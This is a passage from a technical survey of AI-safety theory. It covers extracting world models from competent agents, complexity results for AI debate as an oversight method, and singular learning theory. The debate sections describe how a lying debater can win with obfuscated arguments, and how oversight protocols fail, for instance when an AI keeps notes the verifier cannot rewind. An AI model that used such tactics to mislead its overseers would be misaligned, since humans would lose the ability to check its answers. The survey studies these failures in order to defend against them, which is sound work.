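To test whether smoking affects a patient's type, the observer can make every patient a smoker and repeat the steps, then make every patient a non-smoker and repeat them again. If the two values of p differ, smoking affects type.

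An agent with regret of up to 0.1 may choose the wrong treatment whenever the cure rates differ by no more than 0.1. It can therefore switch treatments anywhere between α = 0.31 and α = 0.44, so the observer's estimate of p can range from 0.11 to 0.27.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. Causal knowledge is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness, which requires the agent to cope with every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. An AI system could cope with most of the changes it encounters in practice without being robust in this sense.

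### Agents that pursue chains of goals

The 2025 theorem from Richens, Abel and colleagues uses varied goals instead of interventions. The environment is a finite Markov decision process without a reward, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state and acts deterministically. A sub-goal is to be in a given set of states or to take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a chain of sub-goals or a choice between several chains, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The agent is competent to depth N if, for every goal whose chains have at most N sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

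The policy of such an agent determines every transition probability approximately. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The extraction algorithm works like this:

1. Give the agent a choice between two chains. If it starts with action a, it must then try action a in state s n times, and it succeeds if at most k tries lead to s′. If it starts with another action b, it makes the same n tries but succeeds if more than k of them lead to s′.
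2. The agent can always get back to s eventually and there is no time limit, so its best chance of success depends only on p, n and k.
3. Raise k from 0. An optimal agent starts with b while "more than k" is likelier, and switches to a when k reaches the median number of successes.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by n to estimate p.

If p = 0.3 and n = 10, the chance of at most 2 successes is 38% and the chance of at most 3 is 65%. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 3, which gives the right value of p. If the agent has only half the best possible chance of achieving its goal, it may switch at 2, 3 or 4.

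A chain with n tries has N = 2n + 1 sub-goals. In terms of N, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error therefore falls as 1/√N even for agents that usually fail, though estimating p from such agents takes much longer chains. For p = ½, a chain of about 200 sub-goals is enough to estimate p to within 0.05 from an optimal agent. For an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible chance of success, the same accuracy takes about 20,000 sub-goals.

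The guarantee is weak for rare events. With 100 tries, an optimal agent treats a transition of probability 0.001 exactly like an impossible one, because zero successes is by far the most likely result. A rare transition can still cause a disaster, so a model extracted this way could omit the transitions that matter most for a safety analysis.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimal only for goals about the next step need not reveal anything. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value of p.

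The goals in the proof are close to direct questions about p. The agent's first action shows which of two bets on p it prefers, and the extraction ignores everything it does afterwards. Unsurprisingly, an agent that chooses well between such bets must have information about p. But an assistant could run errands well and still be very bad at choosing between "at most 30 successes" and "more than 30". In the theorem's favour, the proof needs competence at only a small family of these goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work.

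### Experiments on extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then extracted transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error.

| Steps of experience | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
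|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average.

Longer chains stop reducing the error after a while, probably because the agents' own knowledge is imprecise. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. A probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, roughly the error that remains.

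However, these agents were built with an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model contains one.

### Random agents, hidden states and uneven competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result in three ways. One extension allows the agent to act at random, provided δ is below ½. The method needs this limit because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two chains always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Below the limit, the error still falls as 1/√n, with larger constants.

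A further extension covers agents that can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to them. This works because the goals refer to the true states, and with no time limit an agent that moves at random will eventually make all its tries. It only has to make a good first choice, and it may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and may fail if delay is penalised. This supports the suspicion that the proof tests what an agent knows about p more than how well it navigates.

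The remaining extension uses simpler goals. The agent chooses between r successes in a row and m failures in a row, which have probabilities pʳ and (1 − p)ᵐ. For example, if p is 0.2, an optimal agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row. Those two choices place p between 0.188 and 0.204. With runs of length proportional to n, the error falls as log n / n, faster than 1/√n.

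All these results assume that the agent is about equally competent everywhere. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic. It proves that if a deterministic policy isn't optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, then for every δ below 1 there is some sufficiently long goal on which it fails to meet the competence bound. The result may not apply to an agent with memory, but real systems are clearly better at some things than others.

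Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Their probes ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. The larger number is likelier precisely when p is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so the agent's choices place p between neighbouring points on a grid. For δ below ½, the error is at most

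1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With n = 50, δ = 0.05 and p = ½, this is about 0.025. Unlike the 2025 bound, it doesn't shrink to zero as n grows if δ stays fixed. The certification algorithm takes the true value of p as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore certify an agent's knowledge only of transitions whose probabilities are already known, such as the result of submitting a checkout form.

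### Goals and beliefs together

The extraction theorems take the agent's goal as given. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, even in principle. As Levine puts it, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairs of model and goal.

In the treatment example, one agent might know the patients' types correctly and want to cure them, while another might have the two types the wrong way round and want to leave the patients ill. Both switch treatments at α = 0.375. An observer who assumed the wrong goal would infer a model with the types reversed, and that model would fit every choice.

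The theorems avoid this problem by measuring success in the actual world. If an agent reliably achieves the goals we give it, we can extract the transition probabilities whatever its reasons for cooperating. These probabilities help us predict the effects of its actions, but not what it would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same algorithm then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. An engineer could use this to find an agent's false beliefs, but would have to assume that the agent has a model and acts on it.

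### From recoverable to represented

Richens and colleagues argue that a competent agent's internal activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of those activations. This is right if "encode" means only that someone could run the agent on enough goals and calculate the probabilities from its answers. The table of best actions encodes a model in that sense too. The result doesn't imply that any particular part of the agent stores the model, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan.

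Interpretability researchers look for representations directly, for example by training a probe, a simple function that predicts some feature of the world from the network's activations. Levine cautions that the probe may have found something merely correlated with what the network uses, so researchers also need to change the activation and see whether behaviour changes. Richens and colleagues think this test risks being circular. If we count something as a world model only when the agent adapts its behaviour sensibly to the change, we come close to assuming the causal knowledge we wanted to find.

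*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to state the stronger claim. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a world model that it updates on observations, a planning module that finds candidate actions and predicts their results, and a representation of its values, used to choose among those results. Altair and colleagues run every policy in a class of environments, keep the ones that perform well, and ask whether those must have this structure.

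Robust behaviour in easy environments doesn't require a world model. For example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall solves every loop-free maze without a map or plan. Look-up tables are a more general problem, because any successful policy has a table that behaves identically. But a table that covers every sequence of 100 yes-or-no observations needs about 10³⁰ rows, so Altair and colleagues propose an upper limit n on the length of a policy's description. They also suggest testing policies in a larger class of environments, where a finite table would lack the necessary rows.

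They then posit a function, struct, that gives each policy a degree of agent structure from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function ε such that every policy of length at most n whose performance after t steps is within δ of the ideal satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

with ε tending to zero as t grows and performance approaches the ideal. (The limit in the post sends δ to infinity, which would admit every policy. It presumably should go to zero.)

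Altair and colleagues say that this is not yet a conjecture, because they have specified only the input and output types of most of the functions. The main gap is the definition of struct. If it gave 1 to every short, successful policy, the theorem would be trivially true. The limit also seems too strong. Only finitely many policies have length at most n, so every one of them that eventually performs ideally would need a score of exactly 1. But a sensible definition might give slightly less than 1 to an ideal agent that stored a few opening moves in a small table, even though it would perform just as well.

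A definition of successful behaviour is also missing. In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022), a reader gives the example of a virus that spreads through a population and makes everyone cough. It has a large and reliable effect on the world without planning anything. One could reply that the virus can't pursue other outcomes when its circumstances change. A formal definition would then have to specify what it means for a system to do so.

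### Open questions

The theorems of Richens and his co-authors are ready as stated (grade 1) and have written proofs, so they need a machine check. In the 2025 paper, the general error bound is zero for an impossible transition (p = 0), but the published pseudocode starts at k = 1 and returns an estimate of 1/(2n). A Lean version should use the slightly different estimate from the proof.

MAIS-02 is the problem of finding a finite-sample version of the 2024 theorem. It concerns a finite decision problem of the kind that theorem covers, with binary variables and a known utility function, and an agent whose regret is at most δ under every local intervention, including those that hide observations. Each experiment applies an intervention from the same family and returns one action sampled from the agent's policy, not the policy's exact probabilities. The goal is to find how many experiments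 it takes to determine the causal graph and its probability tables to within η, and how that number depends on δ. Levine suggests starting with two-variable problems, where one can compute exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour and measure how much sampling degrades the extraction.

The problem needs a choice of definition (grade 2). For some values of η and δ, no number of experiments is enough. In the treatment example, an agent that acted as if p were 0.27 would never have regret above 0.1, so no amount of data could reveal that p is 0.2. A precise statement of the problem must therefore specify how large η has to be relative to δ. It must also set a minimum strength for the causal links to be found, a minimum distance from the degenerate cases that "almost all" excludes, and an acceptable probability of error.

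Sampling may be the easier part of the problem. An optimal agent randomises only at exact ties, so each sampled action shows which side of the switch point α is on, and ten experiments can locate the switch to within a thousandth. If δ is 0.01 and the treatments differ by at least 0.04, the agent chooses the wrong one at most a quarter of the time, so a few dozen repetitions reveal its usual choice. The number of experiments probably depends more on how close the problem is to a degenerate case than on sampling. Once the missing conditions are specified, MAIS-02 would be a good task for a prover. With a solution, people could work out how many experiments they need to audit an agent they can only query.

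Two other questions are grade 2:

- Which transition probabilities can we recover from an agent that is competent only at goals stated in terms of its observations? Cifuentes proposes characterising them, but someone must choose what form the answer may take, since "those that every such agent's policy determines" would merely restate the question.
- How much causal knowledge does competence at many goals require? Richens and colleagues show that it requires less than robustness to interventions does, because transition probabilities needn't reveal which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The answer depends on which goals and which causal facts count.

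The agent-structure problem is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), and Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Dovetail's *Defining agents* describes the search for a formal criterion that would determine whether a system contains an agent and where. Even with such a criterion, the model inside might use concepts unlike ours, which is a separate problem that work on natural latents addresses. The agent-structure problem matters most for safety of the questions here, because an AI system's behaviour leaves its goals undetermined and a test that could locate them would help.

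## The computational complexity of debate

Nobody has a test that locates an AI system's goals, but people can still try to check its answers, which is difficult when the answers are too complicated for them to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human who picks the winner. Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination.

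Proponents of debate hope that honest argument wins because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim about people and tasks. Complexity theory can establish when it holds for idealised debaters and judges.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

In the formal model, a program H that runs in polynomial time replaces the human. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve alone. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that such a program can check. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

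Alice wants H to output 1 and Bob wants it to output 0. If both play optimally, Alice wins when there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁, there is a statement x₂, and so on through the debate, that leads H to output 1.

| Debate on question q | Alice wins if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice makes one statement | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice speaks, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
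| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

One direction of the equality in the last row holds because a program can find the winner by working through every possible debate one at a time, storing only the current one, which takes polynomial memory. Conversely, a debate can determine the output of any program that uses polynomial memory, even if it runs for exponentially many steps. Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run, Bob picks the half that looks wrong, and they repeat this on that half until only one step is left for H to check. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, this takes about 100 rounds.

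The same halving works for counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She splits the total into 15 below 50 and 11 above. The second figure should be 10, so Bob disputes the upper half. They keep halving the disputed range until Alice has to claim that one number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13 and rules for Bob.

### Flaws that nobody can find

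These results assume optimal play, which may take exponential time. Bob knew which half to dispute because he could count the primes in each. A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

An obfuscated argument is a false argument that is easy to produce but has a flaw that neither side can find efficiently. Suppose N is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that N is composite, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method finds them efficiently. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. Each time Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. It takes about 300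 rounds to reach a single number, so Bob has almost no chance of ending on a factor, and Alice wins even though her original claim is false.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to have a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The task is a computation of T steps, such as checking a contract clause by clause, and some of the steps consult human judgment.

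1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down every step.
2. Bob checks the steps and either accepts them or points to one that is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Each debater's time is at most proportional to T log T. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question put to a human. The number of these questions is constant and doesn't depend on T. The lie about N no longer works, because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But the method covers only problems where Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full with enough patience. The debaters must also predict human judgments accurately.

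People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second protocol treats each human answer as random. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the bit, so neither can bias it alone. If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks people the question at that step many times and compares their answers with Alice's probability.

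This version needs a stability assumption. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by at most Kδ. Suppose a contract passes only if all 1,000 of its clauses pass. If each clause's chance of passing falls from 1 to 0.999, the contract's chance falls from 1 to about 0.37, and K is about 1,000. For a majority vote among 1,001 answers that are each "yes" with probability 0.7, K is below 5.

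The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K², so the protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repetition can raise this probability. With the published constants, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem, which has a Lean proof with different constants, is a result about growth rates, not a practical procedure.

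### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice breaks a claim into parts without writing out the whole argument. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes".
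2. Alice breaks the current claim into q sub-claims, and Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. Alice gains, on average, if Bob's new distribution implies a change in that direction, and loses if it implies the opposite.
4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debate continues with it for higher stakes.
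5. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimate.

If Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten and neither debater can find it, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same again, the error falls to 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

An honest Alice can win if the argument is stable. A way of combining sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. Without this condition, Bob could start with a badly wrong estimate and return to the truth through changes too small for Alice to profit from. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so when Bob is caught, Alice gains more than all the earlier losses.

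With d levels of sub-claims, an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim in a stable argument expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any strategy for Alice, some Bob holds the average payoff to

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

using a circuit of size proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and Bob's circuit may call copies of Alice. This second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose but can't make lying profitable on average.

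The conditions are demanding. With ten sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. A corollary shows that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at equilibrium if she can answer all the sub-claims and the argument is stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. For ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is about one question in 400,000. The equilibrium also assumes that Bob adapts to a strategy Alice has already fixed.

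The original main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became coauthors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

### Sampling where errors would matter

The same three, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice breaks up a claim and marks each sub-claim true or false. Bob then gives the sub-claims weights so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the sub-claims is the fractional block sensitivity, which corresponds to ρ in the earlier protocol. If this total is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to its weight, and they continue with that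 one until the judge can check what remains.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly marked at least 17 of those 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes the total about 3.9, so a random pick from them finds an error with probability above 1/4. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, so each paper gets a weight of 1. The total is then 50, and Alice loses if the limit is 4.

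If Alice's first answer is false, each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so Bob wins with probability at least ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 debates would expose a lie with 99% probability. Checking the full tree of sub-claims, with 99 branches at each level, would take about 9.5 billion steps. An honest Alice always wins if she has a stable argument and can answer its sub-claims. Both guarantees hold for every question rather than on average.

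Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every step of a fixed argument has sensitivity of at least ρ and its final questions are all different, any checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries. This count includes Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so the bound applies to total computation, not just human time.

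Bob's strategy uses only the agreed rule and Alice's answers, so the judge's own computer could play Bob's part. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves more generally that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient reduces to an argument with a single prover. The same theorem rules out a general method for hiding the prover's evidence from the opponent and judge. A second debater is useful mainly when it can find flaws that random sampling would miss.

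### How much the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. It proves that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. One debater writes out the judge's whole computation, the other gives the location of an error, and the judge checks that location.

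If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing which bits to read at random lowers this minimum by at most a few bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention about 20 bits for a question of a million bits, which is close to the lower bound. For a question of that length and a circuit with n² gates, their method takes about 43 bits.

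### Checking without an honest opponent

Debate assumes that one of the two systems argues for the truth. The classical result for a single untrusted prover, IP = PSPACE, applies only when the verifier can inspect the whole computation. Human judgment is a black box, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that IP = PSPACE fails for some black boxes, whereas the PSPACE theorem for debate holds for all of them. The paper also cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that uses a black box. If the computation's result depends on every black-box answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

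Chen and colleagues avoid this by requiring the result to stay the same when a small fraction ε of the answers change. A false result then requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be wrong, so random checks can find an error. For ε = 1%, about 300 checks find one with 95% probability. The rest of the protocol forces the prover to commit to its answers before the checks.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by restoring the AI system to a saved state between questions, so its answer to one question can't depend on the others. The verifier needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind.

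*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still use the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

### Experiments

None of these theorems establishes how real judges behave. Irving and colleagues tested debate with a classifier as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's value, which makes the task much easier than a debate in words. Guan and colleagues used a similar classifier as the black box in their protocol. The verifier made about 76 queries, even for a computation with 67 million queries, but this count doesn't measure whether the judge's answers were right.

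Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose spontaneously in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. According to Li and colleagues, tests with language models give some evidence that debate helps certain weak judges. These tests don't check the stability that the theorems require.

### Open questions

The theorems on sampling and on how much a judge must read are ready as stated (grade 1) and have written proofs, so they need only a machine check. A new grade 1 problem is whether any problem in P requires the judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits. Proving that one does would show that it needs circuits with at least 8n gates, while the best bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n. Such a proof wouldn't separate complexity classes, but proving that some problem solvable in exponential time requires more than O(log n) bits would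 separate EXP, the class of such problems, from PSPACE.

The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, lists many further questions, written for the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. Later work has changed several of them.

- Can we remove a factor from the size of Bob's circuit, or prove that the bound is tight? For the corrected theorem, replacing 2^(3q) with 2^q is grade 1. Going lower needs a choice of definition (grade 2), because Bob would need some way to describe a distribution without listing all 2^q combinations.
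- Does constructing Bob's strategy require exponential time? The Alignment Project thinks it probably does. This is grade 2, because someone must fix what the construction may use. Without a black box, a proof would probably also show that P ≠ NP, since the construction is slow mainly because it needs the true answers to the sub-claims.
- Is stability the right condition? For black-box judges, the matching bounds of Li and colleagues largely settle this. Whether a protocol can do better with some knowledge of how the judge works is grade 2, because there are many ways to specify that knowledge.
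- Do accidental mistakes require less stability than intentional ones? This is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because "intentional" has no definition. Questions about when pieces of evidence are independent, and about honesty as a weaker requirement than correctness, are also grade 3.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked which problems have an efficient honest strategy even though no human could check the full argument. The two later protocols resolve this for stable arguments. The general question is grade 2 because it depends on what the debaters can compute and what they know about the judge. A negative answer for an explicit polynomial-time judge would prove P ≠ PSPACE, because if P = PSPACE, both debaters could always play optimally in polynomial time. Black-box lower bounds don't require proving P ≠ PSPACE.

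A weaker negative answer would rest on the assumption that some standard problem is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest looking for such conditional lower bounds on Bob's circuit. Many results of this kind rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. However, in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI model had refuted the hypothesis and that Lean had checked the result (许 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). New lower bounds will therefore need a different assumption. A working group is to write a proof that people can read in full.

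The remaining assumption is that the judge answers the final question correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 what debate can verify if the judge errs on a limited set of questions, chosen either by an adversary or at random. This problem is grade 2 because the answer depends on the size of the set and on who knows which questions are in it. A dishonest Bob who knows which questions the judge gets wrong can steer an honest Alice towards one of them. Drawing the sub-claims with trusted randomness would prevent the steering, but a judge who was wrong on 1% of the final questions would still make an honest Alice lose about one debate in 100. In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the protocol guarantees only that a dishonest Alice loses at least one debate in 1,024, so a single loss would be poor evidence that Alice had lied.

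Asking more judges doesn't help if they share a bias. The Alignment Project therefore asks for a protocol in which Bob can block questions that exploit systematic human error. This problem is grade 3 because nobody has defined "exploit" in a way that distinguishes misleading questions from hard ones.

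## Singular learning theory and what training selects

The debate theorems describe debaters at equilibrium. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, guarantees of this kind hold only if training comes close enough to the equilibrium. The outcome of training also matters outside debate, because a large network usually has many parameter settings that fit its training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. The network's behaviour in use depends on which of these settings training finds.

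A network's parameter count alone doesn't determine how well it predicts on new data. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, even random ones, yet networks this large often predict well on new data. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the parameter count with a measure of how many parameter settings near a solution work almost as well.

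### Why networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change of parameters alters the predictions to first order. The second condition means that the model's Fisher information matrix is positive definite. Otherwise the model is singular. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b is singular. Only the product ab matters, so (a, b) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same function, and at a = b = 0 changing either number alone has no effect.

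For a regular model with d parameters, the classical complexity penalty after n observations is (d/2) log n. The data determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so the settings that still fit occupy about n^(−d/2) of the prior volume, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that fraction. In a singular model, the best settings can form a curve or a surface instead of a point. A larger fraction of the prior volume then still fits the data, so the classical penalty is too high.

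### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's predictions with parameters w, and let v(ε) be the prior volume of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. Under the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, for small ε,

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means near-optimal parameters are more plentiful. When m = 1, halving the allowed error requires λ extra bits of precision.

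For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, K ≤ ε means w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2√ε, so λ = ½, the regular value d/2.

For K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]², K ≤ ε means that |ab| ≤ √ε.

1. If |a| ≤ √ε, every b qualifies. This strip has area 4√ε.
2. If |a| is larger, b must satisfy |b| ≤ √ε/|a|. Integrating over a gives an area of 2√ε · ln(1/ε).
3. The total is √ε · (4 + 2 ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½ and m = 2.

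A regular two-parameter loss, a² + b², has a near-optimal area of πε and λ = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the singular loss has a near-optimal area about 10,000 times as large.

### Watanabe's theorem

The theorem assumes that the parameter space is compact, that the prior is smooth and positive everywhere on it, and that K is real-analytic (near each point it equals a convergent power series). It also assumes that the data are independent samples from a distribution the model can represent exactly, so this theory, too, requires realizability. Near the optimum, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio must be at most a constant times its mean.

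The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. Watanabe proved that

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability

where Sₙ is the average surprise of the data under the true distribution. He also proved that the Bayesian prediction's expected KL divergence from the truth is λ/n, plus terms that shrink faster. With 1,000 observations, a regular model with 20 parameters has an expected error of about 0.01, and a singular model with λ = 2 has an error of about 0.002. Unlike the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners, which hold after any number of rounds, this describes only the limit of large n.

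The same expansion applies near each solution separately. If two solutions fit equally well and one has a λ lower by 1, then at n = 10,000 the posterior favours that one by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. If they don't fit equally well, the posterior favours the more accurate one once n is large enough. For example, suppose the simpler solution has a λ lower by 10 but a loss 0.001 higher per observation. The posterior favours the simpler solution until n reaches about 117,000, then switches to the more accurate one. Theorists call this switch a phase transition.

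### Measuring λ near one solution

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the volume to a small ball around one local minimum. For the loss a²b⁴, the local λ is ¼ near a fit with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, and ½ near one with a = 0 and b ≠ 0. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect the local λ, but they can change the usual measures of how flat a minimum is.

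Algebraic geometers can compute λ exactly for small models by resolving the singularities of K. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows that finitely many transformations are enough for any polynomial in two variables. For a large network, Lau and colleagues sample instead:

1. Draw weights near the trained solution w* with density proportional to exp(−tL(w)), where L is the training loss and t = n/log n. An extra penalty keeps the samples close to w*.
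2. The volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ. Weighting it by exp(−tε) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/t.
3. Multiply the average excess loss by t to estimate λ.

The sampler is small-batch gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. It isn't guaranteed to converge on a real network, so researchers check samplers on deep linear networks, where the true values are known, as in *From Global to Local* (2025). Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate on such networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different volume measure that needs fewer samples and works far from a minimum.

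### Results from trained networks

Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was almost zero in every run.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied addition modulo a prime p. Networks on this task often "grok", which means that they fit the training examples early and start to get new ones right only much later. In runs with 1,024 hidden neurons, p = 53 and 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The estimate used only training data, but it changed during a period when training accuracy barely moved.

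Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with low λ, but their formulas don't establish that ordering. For the generalising solution they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is now the number of neurons. At these settings that is 80,896, slightly below half the number of weights (81,408). Their formula for the memorising solution holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second, which gives at most pK/2, or 27,136. The two values therefore aren't comparable, and comparing them directly would give the memorising solution the lower λ. Cullen and colleagues say that the value for the generalising solution is a generic reference value, and that a trained network using fewer distinct neurons would have a lower λ.

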